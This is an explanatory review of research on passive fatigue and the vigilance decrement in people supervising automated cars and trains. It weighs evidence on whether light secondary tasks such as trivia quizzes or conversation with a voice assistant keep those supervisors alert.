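# Adding moderate secondary activity to keep supervisors of automation alert

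## Why supervising automation makes people drowsy, and how this is measured

Here, a supervisor is a person who monitors an automated system and must step in when it fails or signals for help. Examples include drivers of partly automated cars, drivers of many metro trains and control room operators. Because the automation does most of the work, supervisors mostly watch, and people who only watch tend to grow drowsy and respond late. One proposed remedy is to give them a light secondary activity, such as a quiz, a conversation or a small extra duty.

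UDV's *Tiredness and level 3* (2017), a report from the accident research unit of the German insurers, describes a scenario that Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig staged for 60 people in a driving simulator. A driver is going home in the evening after sleeping about five hours the night before. The car has driven itself along a motorway at 120 km/h for twenty minutes without incident when heavy rain sets in. The sensors no longer work reliably, and a sound and a symbol signal the driver to take control. Five seconds later, the car in front brakes hard to 80 km/h. Drivers with the automation on had ten seconds to switch it off, after which the car would slow and stop, or follow the vehicle ahead at a safe distance.

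### What the automation leaves to the person

The simulated car was at Level 3 on the driving automation scale maintained by SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver remains responsible for the driving and must always watch the road. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." The driver therefore has to notice problems unaided, including silent failures, which trigger no alarm. At Level 3, the system drives and the driver may look away, but must take over when alerted and so has to stay fit to drive.

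Regulators have tried to ensure that drivers stay fit to take over. The UN regulation on Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which MarkLines reproduces, requires on-board displays to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the car issues a takeover request. The car must also be able to stop if the driver does not respond. According to TRL (2021), a British transport research laboratory, such systems check every 30 seconds that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as hand position and blink rate.

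Many metro lines run at a grade of automation known as GoA2, in which the train controls its own speed and a driver in the cab monitors the track and the instruments. *Automation and mental workload*, a paper by the accident investigator Mark Young for the European Union Agency for Railways, describes this job on the London Underground. The driver only watches between stations, then repeats the same routine at every station of working the doors, checking the passengers getting on and off, and starting the train.

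### Underload, passive fatigue and the vigilance decrement

Underload is a level of demand so low that attention and performance suffer. Young stresses that the demand is very low but not zero, and that the harm stays hidden until demand suddenly rises. In his example, from September 2018, an Underground train operator faced an unexpected door fault at Finchley Road station after a long quiet spell. The operator bypassed the door interlock, probably without knowing that doors were open, and the train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open and about 30 passengers on board.

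Passive fatigue is the tiredness and disengagement that monotony and inactivity bring on. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* (2017), Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues distinguish it from active fatigue, which comes from effort, as in dense traffic or poor visibility, and from sleep-related fatigue, which comes from too little sleep, long hours awake or the time of day. The distinction matters because rest helps with active fatigue but may do nothing for passive fatigue. Real drivers often have a mix of these kinds, and drooping eyelids look much the same whichever kind caused them.

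The vigilance decrement is a fall in performance rather than a feeling. As monitoring goes on, people detect fewer of the rare events they are watching for, or respond to them more slowly. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, observed it in 117 people who watched a 45-minute video of Level 2 driving and had to report oncoming cars that crossed the centre line. Psychologists still disagree about whether the decrement happens because people get too little stimulation or because watching uses up their attention.

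### Signs of drowsiness

The simplest way to measure sleepiness is to ask people to rate it. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), they rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, and *Beyond the time-on-task* (2025), a study of fatigue in simulated and real driving, uses 6 as the threshold of sleepiness. Being asked can rouse a drowsy person, so Jarosch and colleagues asked only after each eye recording, to keep the question from affecting the eye data.

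Eye measures of drowsiness do not require asking people how sleepy they feel. Cameras record how often people blink, how long each blink lasts, and how far the lids have closed over a period, known as PERCLOS. In the study by Jarosch and colleagues, blink rate rose first and blink duration later, which fits earlier work on the stages of fatigue. Pupils also shrink as people grow sleepy. PERCLOS values from different laboratories are hard to compare because some researchers count the time the eyes are nearly shut and others average how far they are open.

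An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers measure how strong that activity is in each frequency band. Alpha (roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second) and theta (4 to 8) usually strengthen with mental fatigue, and beta (13 to 26) with the effort of staying attentive. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, had 28 people spend an hour supervising a simulated Level 2 car and another hour steering it by hand. All three bands were stronger under automation and grew over time in both modes, and the EEG changed before the behavioural measures did. However, EEG can miss sleepiness. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, found no consistent difference in any band between supervising and driving, although participants felt sleepier when supervising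 and made more of the slow rolling eye movements that precede sleep.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload rather than tiredness. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers usually average the six ratings. In a study by Scanlon and colleagues, participants rated supervising automation at 7.0 and manual driving at 8.2 on a scale from 0 to 20. Other laboratories use different ranges, so a score means little outside its own study.

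### How soon drowsiness sets in

The Braunschweig experiment, which had four groups of 15 drivers, gives the most detailed timetable. Two groups had slept about five hours and drove in the evening; the other two had slept nearly eight hours and drove by day. In each pair, one group drove by hand and the other used the automation, with no phone, conversation or other activity. Trained raters watched the drivers' faces on camera and scored them every five minutes from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired). A score of 3 means moderate tiredness, with the eyes closing for half a second to a second at a time. The table gives UDV's figures for when half of each group had reached that level.

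| Drivers | With automation | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Short of sleep, evening | about 20 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| Rested, daytime | about 35 minutes | few signs within an hour |

Later papers often report this result incompletely. *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant* (Mahajan, Large and colleagues, 2021) gives it as 20 minutes of automated driving against 40 to 50 minutes of manual driving, but doesn't mention that the comparison holds only for the drivers who were short of sleep. Among rested drivers, drowsiness began later, but the contrast with manual driving was sharper. *Asleep behind the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues) gives average ratings for the rested group with automation of 1.6 after 15 minutes, 2.3 after 20 and 3.3 after 35. The rested manual group never averaged more than 1.5.

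The widely repeated figure of 15 minutes also comes from this study. Tiredness ratings rose significantly between the tenth and the fifteenth minute, and UDV concluded that a Level 3 drive without any other activity should not last longer than 15 minutes. This limit is cautious because it is based on the first clear rise in the ratings, when most of the rested drivers were still well short of moderate tiredness.

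Other simulator studies found different onset times. Mahajan and colleagues cite work from 2016 in which most drivers felt sleepier after 15 minutes. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested 48 rested people in the morning and put the onset at about 40 minutes. At that point, alpha activity was stronger and responses were slower than in manual driving. But the drivers pulled over every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which breaks up the monotony, and the differences from manual driving disappeared between minutes 40 and 50 and then returned. The 40-minute figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

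Flynn-Evans and colleagues, a team led from NASA's Ames Research Center, lean toward lost sleep rather than passive fatigue as the explanation for this drowsiness. Their 59 participants usually slept about six hours a night. Each made two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, one driving by hand and one supervising a self-driving car. In the first of three groups, the mean KSS rating was 6.9 after supervising and 5.4 after driving, so the average passed the threshold of 6 only after supervising. Results in the second group were nearly the same. The team thinks the participants were already short of sleep and that driving by hand had masked it.

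Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, tested 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, either by day after a full night's sleep or at night when short of sleep. Level 2 automation made the drivers slightly sleepier overall, but most of the sleepiness came from the night drives, and by day the automation had little or no effect. This is the most serious limit on simulator estimates of how soon drowsiness sets in. Simulator drivers face no danger and have little to look at, and the Braunschweig drivers, unlike those in Sweden, did not have to watch the road. Their onset times probably apply better to an idle person in a dull setting than to an average motorist at noon.

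### Measuring the response

Drowsiness and poor performance do not always go together. In the experiment by Scanlon and colleagues, the supervisors' eyes closed further than the manual drivers', yet both correctly judged about 99% of the parked cars along the road as safe or unsafe. A car appeared every four to six seconds, so there was always something to judge. Studies therefore need to measure what the supervisor does separately from drowsiness.

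Takeover time is the most common measure. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) quotes the international standard, which measures it from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. After a silent failure there is no request, so timing has to start at the failure. In a meta-analysis the paper cites, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds.

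The choice of end point can affect the measured takeover time more than the driver's condition does. Of the tired drivers in the Braunschweig simulator, 90% had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals within 3 to 4 seconds and had switched off the automation within 6 to 7. They took 12 to 15 seconds to also look at the mirror and the speedometer, which UDV treats as a sign that they had grasped the situation.

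Where many events occur in one session, researchers can count. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that the supervisor reports. It cannot stand alone, because someone who reports everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory therefore adds the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events reported as hazards, and derives two numbers from the pair. Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell hazards from harmless events. The criterion (c) is the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting anything, and a positive value means reluctance to report. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the usual formulas are

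d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a supervisor sees 100 hazards and 100 harmless events at the start of a watch and as many again at the end. At the start there are 90 hits and 10 false alarms. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. By the end the hits have dropped to 74, and that can happen in two quite different ways:

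| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| End, more reluctant to report | 74 | 3 | 2.52 | 0.62 |
| End, less able to tell the difference | 74 | 26 | 1.29 | 0 |

Two supervisors can have the same hit rate for different reasons. One still recognizes hazards almost as well as before but has become reluctant to report them, perhaps because they have been so rare. The other can no longer tell hazards from harmless events. Mishler and Chen found both changes over 45 minutes, as sensitivity fell and the criterion for reporting a hazard shifted. Most takeover experiments cannot separate these changes because they present only one alarm per drive and no harmless events for comparison.

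### The inverted U and "moderate" activity

The idea of adding activity is based on an inverted-U curve, which Young's paper for the railway agency reproduces. Performance is best at a middle level of mental workload and worse at both extremes. If the curve is right, a small extra task should help a supervisor who has too little to do and harm one who is already busy. However, the curve has no units, and anyone can place its peak after seeing the results. "Moderate" therefore needs a separate definition, and Mishler and Chen provide a starting point. In the earlier studies they review, the added tasks that helped were mostly infrequent and intermittent and did not overlap with the monitoring. One was a brief voice exchange every 15 minutes in a truck simulator. The harmful tasks tended to run continuously, load the memory and compete with the monitoring. On this basis, moderate activity comes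 in short bouts with gaps between them, requires the person to remember little, and leaves attention free for the monitoring when it is needed. This definition summarises past results, so experiments that vary the amount of activity are needed to test whether it predicts new ones.

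## The case that light activity restores attention

Many drivers already use light activity to counter boredom. Gershon, Shinar and colleagues asked 190 drivers how they stay alert at the wheel (*Usage and perceived effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures for professional and nonprofessional drivers*, 2011). Most turned on the radio or opened a window. Nonprofessional drivers more often talked to a passenger or on the phone, while professionals more often planned their stops, took a nap or drank coffee.

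The argument for giving supervisors something similar to do runs as follows:

1. Supervisors miss failures because monitoring demands too little of them.
2. An added task raises their arousal and keeps their minds from wandering.
3. If the task is light, it leaves enough attention for monitoring.
4. A light task therefore improves monitoring.

These premises support the conclusion only if the gain in alertness exceeds the attention the task takes up and the supervisor directs the recovered attention to the system. A supervisor who is wide awake but absorbed in a conversation can still miss a failure.

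### Why low demand might harm monitoring

Arousal is the general readiness of the brain and body to respond. According to the arousal account, monotony lowers this readiness and slows people's reactions to what they see, and stimulation reverses both effects. Chan and Atchley, in *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued*, base their predictions on a 1908 paper by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, the usual source for the inverted U, the idea that performance is best at moderate arousal. That paper was about how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of forming habits, which is quite different from watching a motorway.

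According to the mindlessness account, the supervisor is awake but thinking about something else. *Driving and Multitasking* (Nijboer, Borst and colleagues, 2016) assumes that people always look for something to do with unused mental capacity, and that they daydream on a dull road. The paper compares an added task to doodling, which has helped people in dull memory experiments, apparently by preventing daydreams. A radio programme takes some attention, but perhaps less than a daydream, which can occupy memory and mental imagery. If so, the task helps only people whose minds would otherwise have wandered.

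Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's available attention shrinks when demand is low. On this malleable-resources account, a sudden emergency can then overwhelm someone who would have coped if they had been busier. Trumbo, Jones and colleagues make a similar case in *Name that tune*, suggesting that the extra load of a song-naming game on quiet highways could lead drivers to devote more mental resources to driving.

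These accounts imply different kinds of task. If low arousal is the problem, the task has to be stimulating, and a dull one could make matters worse. If daydreaming is the problem, something interesting to listen to might be enough. If capacity shrinks as demand falls, the task has to involve some work. All three accounts would fail if monitoring were already hard work, a possibility that Atchley, Chan and Gregersen (2014) acknowledge in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*. If watching uses up attention, a second task could use it up faster.

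### Experiments with people driving by hand

The idea of added activity came mostly from experiments in which people steered the car or truck themselves. In *Effects of rest and secondary task on simulated truck-driving task performance* (1985), Drory had 60 truck drivers, picked at random from a large mining company, drive a simulator for seven hours. Some had a voice task, which Atchley and colleagues describe as periodically reporting the odometer reading. Others had a vigilance task, which gave them something extra to watch for.

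The voice task improved drivers' performance more than the vigilance task did, but drivers doing the voice task also reported more fatigue. An extra half-hour of rest made drivers feel less tired but did not improve their performance. The voice task evidently did not work by making people feel fresher, so a supervisor's sense of tiredness may be a poor guide to whether an added task is working. The weak result for the vigilance task also suggests that giving supervisors more to watch would help less than giving them something to say.

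Much of the case for quizzes comes from an experiment by Oron-Gilad, Ronen and Shinar (2008). Atchley and colleagues cite it as evidence that a trivia game can raise alertness and improve driving. Twelve professional truck drivers each completed five simulated drives: one with no added task, one with music and one with each of three tasks meant to keep them alert.

| Added task | What happened |
|---|---|
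| Trivia questions | Driving did not deteriorate, and heart-rate measures showed higher alertness |
| Choice reaction (a different response to each signal) | The least demanding task; drivers felt sleepier, and their EEG showed lower arousal |
| Working memory | Driving speed fell, and drivers felt more tired and thought the task harmed their driving |

Most of the drivers preferred trivia. In a second experiment they drove better with the game than without it, and the drive seemed shorter to them. These results fit an inverted U, because the least demanding task and the one that loaded the memory both failed. But trivia may have been more interesting, and this comparison cannot separate interest from difficulty.

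Gershon, Ronen, Oron-Gilad and Shinar tested a similar quiz in 2009. Ten people drove a simulator for 140 minutes twice, once with a spoken trivia game that started after the first hour. During the game, their physiological arousal rose, they felt more alert and they drove better. According to Nijboer and colleagues, they held their lane position, speed and steering angle more steadily.

In both the 2008 and the 2009 experiments, the benefit lasted only as long as the game. Because a failure can come at any time, a quiz with the same limit would have to run for most of the watch to keep a supervisor alert. Moderate activity comes in short bouts, so a supervisor might be alert during them and drowsy again in between.

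### Where the benefit was weak or absent

A quiz that is light for one person may be demanding for another. Pandit (2011), in *Fatigued Driving in Young and Older Adults*, compared 34 drivers with an average age of about 21 and 35 with an average age of about 63. After 50 minutes of monotonous simulated driving, they drove for ten minutes without a task and then ten with an automated trivia game. Pandit expected the game to steady the younger drivers' lane keeping but not the older drivers', and found no evidence for this. The age groups did differ in how much their driving changed once the game began. At any age, people with poorer executive function, roughly the ability to direct and switch attention, drove worse during the game. The game always came last, so growing fatigue may have hidden some of its benefit.

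Evidence conflicts on whether light activity helps people who are short of sleep. In *A comparison of three subsidiary tasks used as driver drowsiness countermeasures*, an experiment at Virginia Tech, 12 people drove a simulator from 12:30 to 3:00 a.m. They spent half an hour on each of three tasks, one based on hearing, one on touch and one on sight. None of the tasks kept them alert.

A newer experiment, also with late-night simulated drives, had better results. According to the European Transport Safety Council's summary, *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025), researchers from the UK and China compared five levels of interaction with a voice assistant: none, listening passively, listening for meaning, repeating phrases and answering questions. Repeating and answering worked best, with drivers feeling less sleepy and keeping their lane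 more steadily. Speaking may explain the better results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure, and neither shows that conversation can replace sleep.

Nijboer and colleagues tested how much the form of the task matters. Forty-eight people drove a simulator for two hours. Half had no cars to overtake, and the other half had to overtake about two a minute. Everyone drove for 30 minutes under each of four conditions:

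- no added task
- listening to a popular-science talk show
- a radio quiz, with questions about such a show and answer buttons on the steering wheel
- a similar quiz in which they read both the text and the questions on a tablet

Drivers clearly did worst with the tablet quiz, swerving more than in any other condition and hitting more cars than with the radio quiz. They tended to do slightly better in both radio conditions than with no task, but few of those comparisons were statistically significant, and the researchers call the advantage tentative. Most differences were around 10%.

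The pattern was similar with and without traffic, perhaps because the traffic was still repetitive. The researchers had expected overtaking to keep drivers busy enough that an added task would no longer help. The radio quiz helped no more than simply listening. This favours the mindlessness account, since a talk show can displace daydreams while demanding little. The late-night experiment favours arousal, because its drivers gained most from speaking. Perhaps daytime drivers mainly need something to think about, while sleepy drivers need to respond.

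### Talking to a digital assistant

Conversation is an appealing secondary activity because it leaves the eyes and hands free. In *Driven to Discussion*, a collaboration with Jaguar Land Rover, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2018) tested it on 23 people in a driving simulator in the afternoon. Each person made two half-hour drives behind another car on a quiet motorway, one alone and one with an assistant called Vid. Vid offered reminders, news and route advice, and drivers could also start conversations. They believed Vid was a working prototype, but a hidden professional actor supplied its voice while a second person looked up facts on the internet.

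| Measure (average) | Driving alone | With Vid | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-to-side variation in lane position (feet) | 0.93 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Sleepiness afterwards (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 2.79 | 2.98 | Yes |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, maximum 240) | 76 | 60 | Yes |
| Share of time looking at the road centre | 75.5% | 69.6% | No, but close |
| Blink duration (milliseconds) | 397 | 384 | No |
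| Happiness (−12 to 12) | 6.8 | 5.3 | Yes |

Drivers rated their workload as lower when they had more to do. Large and colleagues think this is because they needed less effort to stay awake. Neither heart-rate variability nor the number of blinks differed between the drives. The drivers were less happy with Vid, and one complained of constant interruptions.

Novelty is a problem for this experiment. One participant was "almost excited" to try out what Vid could do, and half an hour is too short to tell whether that excitement would last for a supervisor who had the same assistant every day. The actor could also hold a better conversation than any car could at the time. Language models have since made such conversations practical, and *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) tests an assistant of this kind in simulated Level 3 driving.

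### From steering a car to watching one

Most of the benefits in these experiments are improvements in steering, usually measured by the standard deviation of lane position, which is how much the car wanders from side to side. But a person supervising an automated car does not steer, so the argument carries over only if whatever steadied the steering also helps people notice that something has gone wrong.

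There is some reason to expect a light task to help supervisors too. They have even less to do than drivers on an empty road, so their minds have more opportunity to wander and they have more attention to spare. On the malleable-resources account, they should gain more from a light task than any of these drivers did.

One problem is that mental load can steady steering even in people who were not underloaded. In *Is Improved Lane Keeping during Cognitive Load Caused by Increased Physical Arousal* (Li, Markkula and colleagues, 2018), 27 people followed a car along a simulated city street for about 15 minutes. In 34-second bouts, they heard digits and repeated either the latest one or a slightly earlier one. Their lane keeping improved during the bouts, even though the drive was short and full of tasks. In the hardest version of the digit task, arousal rose and the drivers' gaze narrowed toward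 the centre of the road. Small steering corrections then became more frequent, and steadier lane keeping followed. Looking straight ahead may help with steering, but it could make a supervisor slower to notice something at the side of the road.

Markkula and Engström, in *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping*, describe a computer model of how arousal could produce this effect. The simulated driver perceives a lane-keeping error p(t), and evidence A that a correction is needed builds up at the rate

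dA/dt = k · p(t).

When A reaches a threshold, the driver corrects the steering. The constant k, called the gain, represents how responsive the brain is, which rises and falls with arousal. If the error stays at p and the threshold is θ, the driver corrects after a time θ/(kp), so doubling the gain halves the delay. Drowsiness lowers the gain, so the car strays further before the driver reacts, and the corrections are few and large. Mental load raises it, which makes the corrections smaller and more frequent, and the car wanders less.

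Markkula and Engström limit their claim to lane keeping, so their model does not establish that a higher gain would also help supervisors notice failures sooner. Their explanation depends on steering being so well practised that it runs alongside the added task without competing for the same attention. Few people have comparable practice at spotting rare automation failures.

Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, reviewed the experiments on mental load while driving. They found that load consistently impaired tasks that were unpractised or variable, but left well-practised, predictable tasks unaffected and sometimes improved them. Keeping a car in its lane is well practised, but judging whether an automated car has misread a junction looks much more like the tasks that load impaired.

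A light task might do little harm when a failure puts an obstacle directly in front of the car. Drivers brake almost automatically for an object that suddenly looms ahead, and researchers writing in the late 2010s knew of no experiment with realistic hazards in which mental load had slowed this response. The task would be more dangerous when the supervisor has to work out that something is wrong, such as when the car gradually drifts or does not slow down when it should.

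A secondary task can also affect steering and detection differently within a single experiment. Engström and Markkula, in *Effects of Visual and Cognitive Distraction on Lane Change Test Performance*, used a test in which road signs instruct drivers to change lanes. Only visual distraction made drivers worse at following their path, and only mental distraction affected how well they detected the signs and chose the right response. In Atchley and colleagues' experiment, students who did a word-association task on and off throughout a 90-minute drive steered more steadily at the start than those who drove in silence, with no difference in alertness on the EEG. Afterwards they recalled 34% of the billboards along the road, against 64% for the silent drivers. Missing a billboard is harmless, but noticing what is outside the car is a large part of a supervisor's job.

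He, McCarley and Kramer (2014), in *Lane keeping under cognitive load*, note that researchers disagree about whether steadier steering is a gain or a loss for the driver. People may steer worse when they think too hard about a practised skill, and an added task may help by drawing their attention away from it. Nijboer and colleagues consider this unlikely for their own drivers, who were under little pressure. To the extent that overthinking does explain the improvement, supervisors would gain nothing, because they are not steering.

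Evidence from real roads is more favourable to the idea. Li and colleagues point out that simulator experiments generally show worse detection under mental load, whereas studies that record everyday driving have found that hands-free phone conversations leave crash risk unchanged or even lower it. One reason may be that drivers pause the conversation when they need to concentrate on the road. In the experiment by Nijboer and colleagues, when quiz questions came up during the first half of an overtaking manoeuvre, drivers left 65% of the radio questions and 68% of the tablet questions until they had finished overtaking.

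This is good evidence that a light task can leave enough attention for driving, but it depends on the driver knowing when driving becomes demanding. Drivers know when they are overtaking, and a supervisor who receives a takeover request knows to stop the quiz. In a silent failure, the supervisor gets no signal to stop, and the quiz might keep them from noticing the failure.

Large and colleagues came closest to testing detection directly. During the second drive, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a car parked on the hard shoulder and walked toward the road. On average, drivers who had been talking to Vid lifted their foot from the accelerator about 170 metres before the parked car, while those who had been driving alone did so only after passing it. Only about eleven drivers in each condition met the pedestrian, which the researchers considered too few for a statistical test. They had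 also staged a lost signal that silenced Vid before the pedestrian appeared, so that the conversation would not distract anyone. The result therefore suggests that people may notice more shortly after a conversation, but it doesn't show how they would respond during one.

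## The case that an added task takes attention from monitoring

Critics of added activity are mainly concerned with how well supervisors monitor during an activity such as conversation. Many vigilance researchers think monitoring demands a great deal, whereas supporters of a light task assume it demands too little. These researchers think that watching for rare, unpredictable events gradually uses up a limited mental capacity, and that a second task uses it up faster.

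### Resource depletion

According to resource theory, people need certain mental resources to keep inspecting a scene, and continuous monitoring drains these resources faster than they recover. People then inspect each new event less well, so they miss more hazards or take longer to spot them. Helton and Russell (2015), who hold this view themselves, describe it in *Rest is best* as arguably the predominant one among active vigilance researchers. They mean specific resources for executive processing, which controls attention and memory, and they distinguish the theory from the popular idea that willpower runs out.

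Absent-minded people do worse than others on a modified vigilance task, as they should if monitors simply become mindless. But Grier and colleagues (2003) point to an earlier experiment with a traditional task, in which absent-minded people did as well as everyone else and rated the task as more mentally demanding. They seem to have kept up by working harder, which is hard to reconcile with mindlessness.

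Ultrasound measurements also support this view. In *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*, the psychologist Gerald Matthews reports that blood flow in the brain slows as performance declines, both in vigilance tasks and over a 36-minute simulated drive. However, blood flow might also slow because people have stopped trying. Matthews acknowledges that attentional resources have no gold-standard measure, and without one it is easy to explain almost any drop in performance as depletion after the fact.

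### Why a spoken task can interfere with watching

In his multiple-resource theory, the psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that seeing and hearing draw on different pools of mental resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and that two tasks interfere most when they need the same pools. Watching a road is visual and largely spatial, so a quiz on a tablet should interfere with it more than an audio quiz, as it did in the experiment by Nijboer and colleagues.

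A driver talking to a voice assistant has to understand the question, search memory and plan an answer. This can compete with working out what the car ahead is about to do, even though the theory seems to favour voice assistants. Spoken words can also call up mental images. A driver who hears "Where are the spare keys?" may picture the rooms at home, which takes spatial thinking even though there is nothing to look at.

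Researchers have tested how separate the pools are by adding memory tasks to monitoring. In a 2004 experiment that Helton and Russell describe, Caggiano and Parasuraman had people watch a spatial display while doing a memory task. Performance declined over time when the memory task was also spatial, but not when it was verbal. On that evidence, a spoken quiz might do little harm to monitoring.

In *Working memory load and the vigilance decrement*, Helton and Russell (2011) had 745 participants watch for a target among letters. Some had to hold verbal or spatial information in memory at the same time, while others did matched tasks with nothing to remember. Both kinds of memory load made the vigilance decrement steeper, as sensitivity fell further and responses slowed more. Since even a spatial load interfered with watching letters, the two tasks apparently shared some executive resources.

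In 2013 Helton and Russell ran a similar experiment with 304 people and a spatial monitoring task. Verbal and spatial memory loads again both lowered sensitivity. This time, sensitivity also declined faster with the spatial memory task than with the verbal one, even among people who had nothing to remember while they watched. So memory load seems to impair monitoring in general, and to impair it more when both tasks are spatial.

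The results of these memory drills are good evidence against giving supervisors something to memorize, but weaker evidence against a talk show or an occasional question, which are more like small talk.

Resource theory also predicts that a change of task will refresh people only if the new task does not use the resources that monitoring has depleted. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell tested this with 266 students, who had to press a key whenever an oval appeared slightly further from the centre of the screen than usual. After about 106 seconds, some students rested, some switched to watching for a letter, and the others carried on. After another 106 seconds, everyone did the oval task again. The table shows how each group had changed since before the interruption. Sensitivity is given as A′, an alternative to d′ on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

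| Interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.016 | 18 ms |
| Watching for a letter | −0.024 | 33 ms |
| None | −0.025 | 70 ms |

Switching tasks limited the slowing but did not improve sensitivity, which improved only after rest. A second experiment, with 521 students, added two memory tasks as interruptions. Performance was again best after rest and worst with no interruption. The declines took only a few minutes, so drowsiness is an unlikely cause. These students stopped monitoring during the interruption, but a Level 2 driver answering a quiz has to keep watching the road, so the quiz would give that driver even less chance to recover.

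### Harder monitoring in a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in people supervising an automated car. Over a 40-minute simulated drive, participants detected fewer and fewer road hazards and responded more slowly. They rated the monitoring demanding and distressing.

A follow-up experiment with 60 drivers, which Rice University (2019) summarizes, tested whether harder monitoring leads to worse detection. The car drove itself through fog at 97 km/h, past other cars waiting at intersections. The driver had to press a button whenever a waiting car was dangerous, meaning that it stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second, and roughly one in 19 was dangerous. A car appeared every two seconds for half of the drivers and every four seconds for the other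 half. The cars either alternated between the left and right sides or appeared on either side at random.

Drivers detected more of the dangerous cars when the cars came less often and when the drivers knew which side to watch. Detection fell after the first ten minutes and then levelled off. The drivers became more reluctant to report hazards and less sensitive to them.

The busier drivers did worse, although a simple underload account predicts that they should have done better. But people do worse at almost any task when it gets harder, so a stricter test of depletion is whether harder monitoring makes performance fall faster over time. Detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition and by 6% in the easiest, but the rates of decline did not differ significantly. With only 15 drivers in each group, the experiment may have been too small to show a difference.

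Judging a briefly glimpsed car every few seconds is also much busier than supervising on an empty motorway. The near-perfect scores in the experiment by Scanlon and colleagues suggest that even frequent judgements need not wear people down if they are easy. The fog experiment shows that monitoring can be demanding, but not that it usually is. Nobody in it had a second task, so it tests a premise of the case against added activity, not the effect of adding one.

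### Phone conversations

The largest body of evidence on talking comes from people driving manually. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (Caird et al., 2018) combined 93 studies with 4,382 participants. Conversations on hands-free and handheld phones slowed drivers' reactions, made them worse at detecting things and led to more collisions. Talking to a passenger had similar effects. The effects were moderate for conversation and large for dialling. In HealthDay's report on the review, co-author Sarah Simmons calls it a common misconception that a task isn't distracting if drivers can keep their eyes on the road.

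Drivers on the phone did little to compensate by slowing down or leaving a bigger gap. This weakens the argument that people can manage the distraction themselves, although drivers may also compensate by pausing the conversation. Phone use could still help drowsy drivers even if it impairs drivers on average.

Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer (2017), in *The Relationship Between Cell Phone Use And Management Of Driver Fatigue*, tested drivers who already had passive fatigue. A simulated car drove itself for 30 minutes and then returned control to the driver. Thirty seconds later, an experimenter started a hands-free conversation with some of the drivers about a close call from their past. Two minutes into the conversation, a van pulled out in front of the car.

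Drivers braked more slowly after automation than after driving by hand, and the conversation did nothing to prevent this. It helped them keep their lane somewhat more steadily, but it also made them worry more about matters unrelated to driving and left fatigued drivers less aware that their performance had suffered. This reduced awareness could be a serious problem for a supervisor, because someone who feels fine is unlikely to ask for a break.

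Mahajan and colleagues attribute the failure to a distressing topic and to conversations that they say lasted only 30 seconds. The topic may well have mattered, given the added worry. But in Matthews's timeline of the experiment, 30 seconds was the delay before the call began, and the call continued until the end of the drive. Drivers had been talking for about two minutes when the van appeared.

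The call also began after the automation had been switched off. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation did not re-engage drivers who were already disengaged, but it did not test whether talking during the automated part would have kept them engaged.

### How far the two sides can be reconciled

Supporters of added activity can reply that the critics tested the wrong kind of task. They can cite Mishler and Chen, who distinguished continuous tasks that load memory from brief, occasional ones. Helton and Russell's tasks loaded memory during monitoring, and Saxby's phone call overlapped with the emergency.

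Resource theorists can accept much of this reply. A question every few minutes takes little attention, and most of that is taken between hazards. Both sides can also agree that monitoring is draining in some settings and dull in others. When Mishler and Chen later compared the two theories directly, they found signs of both depletion and disengagement.

However, the contrast between the two kinds of task is less clear than it appears in the reply. The talk show and radio quiz in the experiment by Nijboer and colleagues were continuous too, but they did no harm. Memory load and overlap therefore seem to explain the harm better than continuity does. The benefits were also mostly in steering, and the harm mostly in detection or reaction time. Saxby's phone call likewise steadied steering without speeding up braking.

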